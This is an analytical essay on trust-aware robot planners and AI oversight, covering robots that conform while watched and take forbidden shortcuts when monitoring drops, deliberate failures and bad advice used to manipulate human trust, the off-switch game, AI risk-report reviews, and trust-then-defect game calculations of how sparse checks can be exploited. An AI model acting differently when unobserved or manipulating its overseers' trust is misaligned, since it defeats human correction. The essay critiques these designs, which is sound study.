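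When trust started at the lowest level, this policy had a discounted cost of 179.34, against 415.89 for always following the expected plan. This 57 per cent reduction is much larger than in the coffee example, but it comes entirely from switching plans on the fourth task, because the two policies differ only at trust level 4 and this planner gives each trust level its own task. A different fourth task could have made the reduction much larger or smaller. Solving the upper layer took about a fifth of a second.

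Zahedi and Sreedharan tested how much the policy depends on its inputs by varying them on the office maps from their experiment. They tried constant monitoring probabilities from 0 to 1, probabilities that fell from 1 in equal steps, discount factors from 0.001 to 1, three sets of trust values and ten random task orders. Most settings gave a policy of following the expected plan at the two lowest trust levels and the cheapest plan at the two highest, which switches one level earlier than in the rover and coffee examples. They used the same policy in their study with 79 people, and the monitoring probabilities estimated from that study also produced it.

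Zahedi and Sreedharan call the policy very robust, but part of that robustness comes from the maps. The task for the top trust level is the errand between two rooms where the expected route costs 500 instead of 19, so the robot would conform only if it were almost certain of being stopped or faced a very large penalty. The cost of the robot's cheapest plan also rises with trust, from 6 at the lowest level to 8 at the third and 19 at the fourth. A robot that only minimises cost therefore has some reason to avoid gaining the supervisor's full trust, because it brings a harder errand. Repeating the tests with the same task at every level, as in the coffee example, would help a designer see when trust justifies a switch. The tests also didn't vary the rules for how trust rises and falls, which the policy also depends on.

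### What the planner takes for granted

The planner assumes that the robot's own model is correct, and therefore that the cheapest plan always works unless someone stops it. The chance that the model is wrong must be handled separately, because nobody can correct a plan they aren't watching.

It also assumes that the robot knows the current trust level, because the supervisor reports it or answers questions about it. As the questionnaire results showed, the level only weakly predicts whether a particular person will watch. In the coffee example, a robot that mistakes level 2 trust for level 4 takes a route with an average cost of 14.9 instead of 12, and will probably lose trust as well.

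Finally, the tasks are independent, and the supervisor carries no information from one to the next. Explaining the short route once doesn't make it less surprising later, so the robot incurs the cost of explaining every time. A real supervisor might remember. If a single explanation made the short route the expected one permanently, all later deliveries would cost 6, and the discounted total would be 60 plus the cost of explaining. Starting from level 1, this would beat the best policy in the table as long as the explanation cost less than about 43. In that case, if the supervisor would believe the explanation, the robot wouldn't need to wait for them to stop watching before it took the short route.

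### When the robot can't observe trust

Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest extending their planner to cases where the trust level is hidden. The standard tool for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker doesn't know which state it is in. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Its policy assigns an action to each belief.

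*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, describes a planner of this kind, the trust-POMDP. A robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, one at a time. The person sees which object the arm is moving towards and can either let the arm continue or step in and move the object themselves. If the robot succeeds, the team earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, 4 points if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. If the person steps in, the team earns nothing. The person watches throughout, so in this experiment trust affects whether they intervene, not whether they watch.

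Chen and colleagues estimated how people behave from 222 online participants, who rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 after every object. In the resulting model, trust $\theta$ after an event $e$ follows a normal distribution around a linear function of the trust before it:

$$\theta_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\,\theta_t+\beta_e,\;\sigma_e^2)$$

An event combines an object with an outcome, such as "the robot moved the can" or "the person took the glass". Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, while interventions left it the same or slightly lower. Trust then determines $b$, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object, and they leave the robot alone with probability

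$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b\,r^{S}+(1-b)\,r^{F})}}$$

where $r^S$ and $r^F$ are the points for success and failure. For the wine glass, the expression in brackets is $12b-9$. Someone who thinks the robot has a 75 per cent chance of success is equally likely to step in or not. At 90 per cent they leave the robot alone 86 per cent of the time, and at 60 per cent only 14 per cent of the time. So a fairly small change in trust can decide what happens to the glass. For a bottle the same formula never gives less than a 27 per cent chance of intervention, even if the person is certain that the robot will succeed, which shows how rough the model is.

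A simpler model, in which people's estimates of success didn't depend on trust, fitted the data almost as well. The log-likelihoods were −153.4 with trust and −156.4 without it, and a standard penalty for the extra parameters would remove most or all of that difference.

### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a "myopic" robot that ignored trust and moved the most valuable objects first: the glass, the can and then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles, where people had little reason to interfere, and left the glass until last. It estimated trust from the person's actions and its model of human behavior, without access to the questionnaires. In both experiments, the robot successfully moved every object that people let it move.

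In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot and decided when to step in. The trust-POMDP group scored moderately more points (an effect size of 0.4 standard deviations) and intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass. Another 20 people, ten in each group, worked with a real robot. The difference in points was larger there (an effect size of 1.5) and statistically significant, though its size is uncertain with such small groups. Nobody in the trust-POMDP group stopped the real robot from taking the can, and interventions on the glass were 71 per cent lower.

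The robot may not have needed a model of trust to achieve this. Average trust developed similarly in both groups. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to early successes having more influence, so the myopic robot gained a lot of trust when people did let it move the glass or the can at the start. The groups differed in how much people had already seen of the robot when it reached for something fragile. A fixed rule to move the fragile things last might have worked just as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

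The robot's perfect record also made every intervention a mistake. Under those conditions a planner that reduces interventions is bound to look good.

When Chen and colleagues changed their model so that early successes raised trust more, the planner moved the can second instead of fourth to gain more trust from that success. Plans like this are also much harder to compute than the four-level policy. The number of states in the table-clearing task grows as $4^N$ for $N$ objects, and Chen and colleagues estimated that their solver could handle about nine objects.

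### Asking for help

A robot that isn't sure of its supervisor's trust can also ask them to take over. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when objects were easy to reach and 75 per cent of the time when they were behind obstacles. A supervisor watched through cameras and could interrupt at any time, or take over with a joystick if the robot asked.

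Mangalindan and colleagues used the behaviour of 33 people to estimate a model with only two hidden levels of trust, high and low. People almost always let the robot try easy objects. They let it try hard ones 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. A success on a hard object restored low trust with probability 0.64, and a request for help with one restored it with probability 0.13. A success on an easy object didn't restore it. These estimates are uncertain because low trust was rare in the data, and the error on the 0.64 is about 0.27. Still, they conflict with the assumption in Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner that every expected delivery raises trust by a level. If routine work doesn't repair trust, a robot seen taking a strange route could make many ordinary deliveries without returning to level 4.

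*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also uses two hidden trust levels, but the chance of moving between them depends partly on how the robot responds after a failure. A planner built on that model could choose the robot's messages as well as its plans.

Under Mangalindan and colleagues' best policy, the robot never asked for help with easy objects, and asked with hard ones until the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. The scoring rules explain most of this threshold. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, an interruption earned nothing and a request for help earned 1. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object earns $0.75\times3-0.25\times4=1.25$ points on average. The chance of interruption lowers this to 1.18 points at high trust and 0.54 at low trust, so trying and asking earn the same on average when the probability of high trust is 0.73. Here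 too, a robot that considered only the present task would switch at practically the same point, provided it had a good estimate of whether the supervisor would interrupt.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this trust-aware robot and with one that never asked for help. Median scores were 84 and 69, respectively, and people reported more trust in the trust-aware robot. The experiment didn't include a robot that always asked for help with hard objects, so it can't separate the benefit of tracking trust from the benefit of asking for help. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that always asking would earn 1 point per hard object, compared with 1.02 for never asking.

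### Why the most trusted robot isn't always the best

In the table-clearing experiments, more trust led to fewer unnecessary interventions. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot with a 90 per cent chance of dropping the wine glass. An attempt on the glass is then worth $0.1\times3-0.9\times9=-7.8$ points on average, while an intervention is worth 0, so the robot does better if the person steps in. The trust-POMDP planned to start with the glass, when trust was still low and the person was most likely to take it.

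Next they allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points. The new plan began with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, the robot inferred low trust and soon moved on to the glass. If the person left it alone, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust, and only then reached for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses only 0.9 points, so, ignoring the small discount, it is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass.

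Chen and colleagues compared this performance-maximising policy with one that only maximised trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the performance-maximising policy scored −1.33 on average and the trust-maximising one −1.67. Maximising trust can reduce performance because a person who trusts the robot too much will let it break the glass. But the effect size in this task was only 0.1, because the trust-maximising robot also had a reason to avoid being seen to fail. It reached for the glass at the start, when the person would probably intervene.

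Chen and colleagues didn't test deliberate failures on people. A robot that dropped bottles on purpose would lead a person to act correctly with the glass by making them falsely believe that it can't handle bottles. A plain warning would be more honest, but this robot arm couldn't speak. Chen and colleagues also doubt that a warning would always be enough, and give the example of Tesla drivers who may ignore instructions to keep their hands on the wheel after thousands of trouble-free miles.

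How a planner treats trust also depends on what its designer assumes about people. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. When the robot assumed that a distrustful person would use their own judgement instead of its advice, it gave honest advice. When it assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, low trust became as useful as high trust. The robot then deliberately gave bad advice when trust was near the middle of the scale, to push trust down, since failures change trust faster than successes.

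Guo and colleagues corrected this with an additional reward for gaining trust, which shrank as the mission went on. When initial trust was 0.67, the correction lowered the mission score only slightly, from −798 to −801. When initial trust was 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833. These figures are for a robot with accurate sensors and a person who really does do the opposite. The study is a simulation, and its evidence that people behave this way comes from interactions between humans. Designers should still check what a planner does when trust is low, because a planner rewarded only for the task could still lower people's trust in the robot.

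People may also take advantage of a robot they trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive a simulated car while an automated car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane. Each person encountered three versions of the automated car, for 20 merge attempts each. One was predictable and accommodating, and another was deliberately unpredictable so that drivers would be cautious and let it in. The third switched to unpredictable behaviour when fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merge attempts had succeeded, or when it estimated that the driver expected it to give way.

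The accommodating car got the highest trust rating, with a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. It was also the worst at merging, because drivers learned that it would yield and increasingly refused to make room. The switching car merged about as well as the unpredictable one, although many people found it uncomfortable to drive beside. The automated car and the driver were competing for the same piece of road, which makes this experiment a poor model for a supervised robot. A supervisor can more easily stop a robot whose actions are predictable, so a robot that became less predictable to get its way would weaken the supervisor's check on it.

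## Deciding whether the trust is warranted

A planner that builds trust in order to use it later can work as designed and still leave the supervisor worse off if the robot doesn't deserve the trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan set this problem aside by assuming that the robot's map is correct, in which case they see no danger in a supervisor who trusts the robot completely and never watches it. They acknowledge that the map could be wrong. A designer who can't assume the map is correct has to find out whether a supervisor would be right to leave the robot unwatched on the 6-unit route.

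### The right amount of trust

Zahedi and colleagues offer a formal test. Trust in a robot is appropriate, for a given contract, if the probability that the person gives to the robot's meeting the contract equals the robot's real probability of meeting it:

$$\sum_{\mathcal{M}}P(\mathcal{C}^H\mid\mathcal{M})\,P(\mathcal{M})=P(\mathcal{C}^R\mid\mathcal{M}^R)$$

The left side is the supervisor's estimate, and the right side is the real chance that the robot, acting on its own model, meets the contract. A supervisor who estimates 0.9 trusts the robot too much if the real chance is 0.6 and too little if it is 0.99.

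The robot can't safely supply the right side itself, because if its map wrongly shows an open door, it will compute a probability of 1 for a route that never works. Someone has to measure the real chance by other means.

Defining the contract takes as much care as estimating the probabilities. In the framework, the contract comes from a third model, which describes how the supervisor thinks the task should ideally go and is separate from the supervisor's beliefs about the robot. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that all trust in AI is trust in some contract and that people who discuss it must make the contract explicit. For example, under the coffee robot's best policy for repeated deliveries, about 81 of every hundred attempts bring coffee to the room, but only 19 use the route the supervisor expects. A supervisor's estimate of an 80 per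 cent chance of success is therefore almost exactly right if the contract is "bring the coffee", but about four times too high if it is "bring the coffee by the route on my map".

Zahedi and colleagues also give a rule for when a person will accept a robot's decision. Let $P$ be the person's probability that the decision meets the contract, $U_+$ the value of success, $U_-$ the (negative) value of failure and $K$ the cost of turning the decision down. The person accepts if

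$$P\,U_+ + (1-P)\,U_- > -K$$

Suppose the supervisor values a good delivery at 10, a failed one at −90, and sending the robot away at −5, because the supervisor then has to fetch the coffee. Accepting is better if $10P-90(1-P)>-5$, so the probability of a good delivery, $P$, must be above 0.85. A supervisor who estimates $P$ at 0.9 accepts, expecting an average value of 0 rather than the −5 from refusing. But if the real probability is 0.6, the average value of accepting is −30.

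This rule tolerates more error than the equation. A supervisor who estimates 0.9 when the true value is 0.99 trusts the robot too little but still makes the right choice, because both numbers are above the 0.85 threshold. Errors do harm when the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of the threshold. The rule leaves out the option of accepting the decision and watching, which matters for a supervised robot.

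### What caused the trust

A user's trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. In their example, a company with a large budget pays for both an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface may be right about its accuracy, but would trust it just as much if the accuracy fell. They cite a study in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without making them significantly more accurate, and an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

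A supervisor can have the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, though warranted trust will mostly be appropriate. The difference matters when the robot changes. If an update lowers its real chance of success from 0.9 to 0.6, warranted trust will tend to fall, while trust based on its polished casing will stay the same.

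Jacovi and Miller suggest an experiment to tell warranted trust from unwarranted trust. The experimenter measures a person's trust, changes how good the system really is (by making it worse, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measures trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Yang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with memory aids of differing reliability. Trust followed the aid's reliability but ended below it in all three groups, so people can base their trust on how reliable a system is and still trust it too little.

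The same test applies to distrust. A supervisor stops the robot on the 6-unit route because their own map rules the route out. They would stop it whether or not the route works, so their distrust is unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's definition. Such unwarranted distrust is the best argument for letting the robot depart from expectations at all. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner, however, waits to depart from them until the supervisor is less likely to be looking, which leaves the distrust uncorrected.

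### What three expected deliveries prove

In that planner's model, the supervisor's trust can rise from the lowest level to the highest after three successful deliveries on the expected route. The robot then takes the short route for the first time, when the supervisor has only those three deliveries as evidence.

Under Zahedi and colleagues' framework, successful deliveries by the expected route give the supervisor little evidence about the short route. Suppose the supervisor thinks that two models of the robot are equally likely. In one, both routes always work. In the other, the expected route always works and the short one fails a tenth of the time. The supervisor's probability that the short route will work is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.9=0.95$. Deliveries by the expected route are certain to succeed under both models, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay even and the probability stays at 0.95,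 whether the supervisor sees three deliveries or three hundred. Ten successful trips by the short route would raise the probability of the first model to 74 per cent, but only if the supervisor knew which way the robot had gone.

That example is too strict in one respect, because the robot uses the same wheels, battery and grip on the cup for both routes. If the supervisor also considered a model in which the robot drops a tenth of all coffees on any route, each success on the expected route would be evidence against that model. A good record on the expected route is therefore evidence about the parts of the job that both routes share, but it gives no information about the action that makes the short route short, which the supervisor's map rules out.

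Jacovi and Miller's test gives a harsher result. If someone made the short route much less reliable just before the robot's first departure, the supervisor's observations would be the same, so their trust wouldn't change. Any trust they have in the robot on that route is therefore unwarranted, even if it turns out to be the right amount.

Jacovi and Miller call trust based on a track record extrinsic trust, and compare it to trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. This trust requires future cases to resemble those in the record. They warn that conditions can drift over time, usually because the outside world changes. Here the robot itself causes the change because trust has risen, so the record stops being relevant when the supervisor begins to rely on it.

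They also describe intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how a system reaches its decisions, as when someone trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The person has to understand the system's real reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning. A supervisor who sees on the robot's map that the door is open, and who can check the door, has grounds for trusting the short route before the robot has ever used it. Someone who doesn't know what a sound route looks like can't gain trust this way, however clear the display is.

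### How safe the short route has to be

Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest a remedy for a robot that may be wrong about its task: add a large penalty to the planner for failures that happen while nobody is watching. They don't work it out in numbers, but the repeated coffee delivery can serve as an example. Suppose the short route, when unwatched, fails with probability $q$ and then does harm $H$, measured in the same units as the route costs. Suppose also that a watching supervisor always stops the robot before any harm is done. One attempt at the short route then costs on average

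$$(1-\omega)(6+qH)+20\,\omega$$

The expected route costs 12, so the short one is worth taking only if

$$qH<\frac{6-14\,\omega}{1-\omega}$$

At the top trust level, where $\omega=0.233$, the limit on expected harm per unwatched trip is $2.738/0.767$, or about 3.6. If the expected harm is higher, the robot should keep to the expected route at every trust level.

Zahedi and Sreedharan also propose that an unwatched failure should greatly reduce trust in the robot. In this example, that would make the short route less rewarding but wouldn't change the limit. At the limit, the robot gains nothing by taking the short route, so it has no use for high trust and losing that trust wouldn't deter it. The designer has to get $q$ and $H$ right, since the threat of lost trust won't make up for a mistake in either.

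The limit also rises as the supervisor watches less, which is awkward. It would be 5.1 if the supervisor watched only a tenth of the tasks, and 6 if the supervisor watched none. With less watching, the robot loses less by being stopped, so it can take more risk to others on the trips that nobody sees.

| Harm from one failure, H | Highest acceptable failure rate, q | Clean runs needed to show it at 95% confidence |
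|---|---|---|
| 17 | 21% | 13 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.36% | about 840 |
| 10,000 | 0.036% | about 8,400 |

In the first row, the only harm is the missing coffee, valued at 17 in the example. A harm of 1,000 might be a scalded visitor. The last column is calculated from the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs, $(1-q)^n$, which first falls below 5 per cent at 838 runs when the failure rate is 0.357 per cent. The calculation is sensitive to how often people watch. With the slightly higher monitoring rate in Zahedi's dissertation, 0.282, the limit drops to 2.9 and the number of runs rises to about 1,050.

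By comparison, three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent. The three runs that raise trust to its highest level are also on the other route.

A designer could reasonably ask for less than 95 per cent confidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the expected rate after $n$ runs without a failure is $1/(n+2)$, which falls below the limit after about 280 runs. Someone who cares only about average cost could switch then. But a single failure would double the number of runs required, and there is more reason for caution if the people harmed get nothing from the saving.

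The figures also assume that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. If a door is always locked, one or two trips may be enough to find that error in the map. Hundreds of runs are needed to find hazards that come and go, such as a wet floor or a child in the corridor. If someone rearranges the building, part of the count has to start again.

In the planner's model, a watching supervisor always stops the robot from taking the short route, so the robot completes it only when nobody is watching. At 62 completed trips per hundred attempts, it would need about 1,350 deliveries to collect the 840 runs, and it would expose people to the risk before anyone had shown that the risk was acceptable. If the real failure rate were 1 per cent, the first failure would come after a hundred short trips on average. By then the robot would have saved about 360 units, and it would lose 1,000 from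 the failure.

Jacovi and Miller list three ways to gain extrinsic trust, and two of them avoid this. One is a test set, which lets the designer choose the cases, for example by running the short route at night when the corridors are empty. At three minutes a run, 840 runs would take 42 hours. Another is for an expert to vouch for the route, so that the supervisor trusts the robot by proxy, but the supervisor then has to judge the expert. The third, data from actual use, gives the most realistic cases but little control over them. Night tests are less realistic because there are no children in the corridors. A simulation is faster still, but if it runs on the robot's map, it can't reveal that the map is wrong.

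The robot's planner would never choose these tests, because 840 runs at 6 units each total 5,040 units, while the savings it could ever make on this errand, with a discount factor of 0.9, are at most 60 units. A designer with a fleet of robots and years of deliveries ahead would judge this differently, and should make the decision outside the planner.

Much weaker evidence is enough, though, when the expected plan is very bad. On the errand between two rooms, the robot's map gives the expected route a cost of 500 and the robot's own route a cost of 19. If being stopped still has a cost of 20, the limit on $qH$ at the top trust level rises from 3.6 to about 630. Even with a harm of 1,000, the robot's route would be worth taking at failure rates up to 63 per cent, and four runs without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is below that. This result depends on the 500, which comes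 from the same map that the supervisor has no reason to believe yet, but the supervisor could check that figure by going to look at the route.

### When the robot should defer

Besides doing what the supervisor expects or departing from it, the robot could propose the short route and let the supervisor decide. Zahedi and Sreedharan note that a designer could deliberately make the robot uncertain about its task, which they liken to the recommendations in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). In that game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off. Only the person knows $U$, the value of the action to them.

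If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ to the person on average, and the better of the robot's other two options is worth $\max(E[U],0)$. The first value is never smaller than the second, so the robot has no reason to prevent the person from switching it off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90 per cent chance that the short route is fine, which would save 6 units, and a 10 per cent chance that it crosses a room where the robot would spoil an experiment, which would lose 30. The route people expect has a value of 0. Taking the short route without waiting for approval has an expected value of $0.9\times6-0.1\times30=2.4$. Waiting for a supervisor who knows about the experiment has an expected value of $0.9\times6=5.4$. The difference of 3 is the average harm that the supervisor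 prevents.

The advantage of waiting shrinks if the supervisor makes mistakes. If they decide wrongly with probability $e$, in either direction, waiting is worth $5.4-8.4e$, which exceeds the 2.4 from going ahead as long as $e$ is below about 36 per cent. If they always stop the short route because their map rules it out, waiting is worth nothing and going ahead is better by 2.4. The coffee supervisor is in this position, which is why a cost-minimising robot has reason to avoid them. The supervisor's veto is useful only if it depends on whether the route is good, so showing them the open door makes deference more valuable and the route less surprising.

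Carey (2018) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error can remove the robot's uncertainty, and with it the robot's reason to wait, where it is most needed. CIRL is a formal game in which a robot learns what a person wants while working for them. If the designer forgot to represent the experiment, the robot is certain that the short route saves 6 units. It then calculates that waiting can only lose value, since the supervisor might wrongly say no, so it overrides the supervisor in the one case in which the supervisor knows better. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small part of the software, which engineers have checked separately, works as intended.

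There is also a good argument against too much deference. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who gives a series of orders and sometimes gives the wrong one. A robot that follows every order repeats the person's mistakes, but one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far can recognise an order that doesn't fit them. Milli and colleagues proved that when the person is not perfectly rational, such a robot can do better than one that simply obeys. For example, if a supervisor has sent the coffee by the quickest route ninety-nine times and then picks a slow one by accident, they would probably be glad to have the robot ignore that order.

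Milli and colleagues also found a limit to their own argument, because a robot can lose its advantage over plain obedience if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the supervisor wants short routes but also wants the robot kept out of the laboratory, and the robot's model contains only route length. Every order to go round the laboratory then looks like a mistake to the robot, and it overrules the supervisor each time. They also looked for ways to detect a faulty model. After a single order, the natural guess is that the person wants whatever would make that order right, so a robot that starts disobeying at once probably has a faulty model. They concluded that robots might decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience.

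The robot in Milli and colleagues' study and a trust-aware robot both conform at first and deviate later. The first does so once it has learned more about what the person wants, whereas the trust-aware robot does so once the person watches less, even if it has learned nothing in the meantime. A designer could combine the two by using trust to estimate when a deviation is unlikely to be stopped, and requiring separate evidence that the supervisor would approve of it. Without this requirement, a low monitoring probability can improve a plan's score without making the plan any better for the person.

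### Trust that rests on what a system can't do

As with the coffee robot, people can also trust a system because it lacks the ability to do much harm. The same argument has been applied to AI models, where the stakes are far higher. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a report judging that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

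Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their own review was also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. When the public relies on outside experts to judge such a report, its trust depends on how much those experts were allowed to see.

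The reason for trusting a system matters because the risk of harm is the chance that the system attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 10 per cent and 1 per cent, which makes the risk 0.1 per cent. If a later version is no more likely to try but would succeed half the time, the risk is 5 per cent, fifty times as high. People could not predict this increase from the earlier record, because it shows only what the system did when it was likely to fail.

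Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives both kinds of grounds for trust. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later claim relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. The argument from experience has the same gap as the one from the three expected deliveries, since a new model may differ from earlier ones in the respect that matters.

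Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models rose slightly within a year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, the company's rating was "low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) also judged a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. This improvement doesn't prove that the newer model could evade its overseers, but it means that July's evidence of limited capability can't simply be applied to it.

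It is hard to say how long such evidence stays valid. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI systems that help to improve themselves might suddenly become much more capable. Cotra also points out that good scores on tests of a model's behaviour may only mean that training taught it to do well on those tests. Jacovi and Miller have this failure in mind when they ask whether the evaluation itself deserves trust. Cotra proposes that companies and outside evaluators publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

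The coffee robot's designers have an easier job, because they can usually list the changes that would mean it was no longer harmless. If a supervisor lets it work unwatched near the laboratory because it can't open doors, the supervisor should start watching it again when an update enables it to open them.

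## How a record of compliance can be exploited

A robot whose behaviour depends on whether anyone is watching can comply while the supervisor checks it and deviate once the checks become rare. Its record will be spotless until then. Watching the robot again after an update is a good precaution against risks the update introduces, but it doesn't help here because the robot can deviate without any change to its software.

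*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) warns that a robot working repeatedly with one person might behave safely until the person stops observing it, then break that trust when the stakes are high. The paper leaves this problem to future work because its model covers a single task, but its example shows where the motive could come from. A robot has to bring an employee coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. Making two separate deliveries scores 14 in the robot's planning model, and carrying everything on one tray scores 10, where lower is better. Some supervisors don't mind the single tray, but others think the coffee may spill on the parcel, and the robot doesn't know which kind it is working for. The robot has a more efficient plan that some supervisors would stop if they saw it, even though it doesn't aim to deceive anyone.

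Economists studied the general problem much earlier. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and the second party can show its reliability only through its actions. The second party therefore benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate information or doing useful work, which helps explain why long-term arrangements can succeed without a binding contract. But Sobel also described situations in which the second party benefits from exploiting that reputation.

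A supervisor can use a record of compliance to rule out robots that are careless from the start. But a robot that always complies and one that complies only until it is trusted behave alike in every early task, so a longer record of early compliance doesn't help to tell them apart. The difference shows only when the second robot deviates, and by then the supervisor is checking less.

### The trust-then-defect game

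In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) worked out the payoffs of such a strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Checking whether the other player cooperated reduces a player's payoff by 0.25.

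The trusting player follows the rule that Perret and colleagues later used to measure trust. It checks its partner's move every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the partner's defections by $\theta$, and then checks only with probability $p$. Before that point, and after any defection it discovers, it plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. The second strategy exploits this by cooperating until it reaches the same threshold and then defecting in every round.

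Take a game of 50 rounds with $\theta=3$. Both players cooperate in the first three rounds, which leaves 47. A partner that goes on cooperating earns 47 from them. A partner that starts defecting earns 2 per round until a check exposes it, and nothing afterwards, because the other player then defects too. It gets the 2 in the first of these rounds for certain, in the second with probability $1-p$, in the third with probability $(1-p)^2$, and so on. Its expected total is

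$$2\,\bigl[1+(1-p)+\dots+(1-p)^{46}\bigr]=\frac{2\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^{47}\bigr]}{p}$$

If the trusting player checks a quarter of the rounds, as Han and colleagues usually assume, this comes to 8, compared with 47. If the player checks 1 per cent of rounds, it comes to about 75. The two strategies earn the same when $p$ is about 3.4 per cent, so with these payoffs fairly rare checks are enough to make defection a bad choice.

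However, that figure assumes that the partner must either defect from the fourth round on or never defect. A partner that knows when the game will end can do better by waiting. With checks in a quarter of rounds, its best plan is to cooperate until three rounds remain and then defect, for a total of about 48.6 instead of 47. Even a check in every round wouldn't prevent a defection in the last one, since there is no later round in which to punish it. Similarly, a robot that is about to be replaced has little reason to protect its reputation. An uncertain end avoids this problem. If every round has a 98 per cent chance of being followed by another, which also gives 50 rounds on average, the partner faces the same choice each time, and checks in about 2 per cent of rounds are enough to deter defection.

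Forgiveness matters much more. The defector in this game never reforms, so a single check ends all cooperation. But tit-for-tat forgives a partner that starts cooperating again. Suppose the partner defects until it sees the other player retaliate, and cooperates from then on. With checks in a quarter of rounds, four of its defections go unpunished on average, and it gains 1 from each. It then loses 1 in the round when both defect, and 2 in the next round, when it cooperates while the other player is still retaliating. It finishes with 48, more than the 47 it would have scored by playing honestly. Han and colleagues didn't study this strategy, which does better than honest play whenever $p$ is below about a third.

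The supervisors in Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment watched about 23 per cent of tasks at the highest trust level. That is well above the 3.4 per cent needed to deter a robot that expects to lose all trust for good if a check exposes it, but below the third needed to deter one that can win the trust back with a few ordinary deliveries. It would not deter the coffee robot, because one delivery made as expected restores the level of trust it lost.

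### When one act is worth more than the relationship

The game also offers the same small temptation in every round. A robot that handles money, drugs or access to a building might have one opportunity that is worth far more than its daily work. Let $G$ be the gain from that single act, in units where one round of honest cooperation is worth 1, and suppose the opportunity comes just after the partner has gained trust. If a check exposes the act, the partner earns nothing from then on. Otherwise it goes back to cooperating for the other 46 rounds. The act pays if

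$$G+46\,(1-p)>47,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad G>1+46\,p$$

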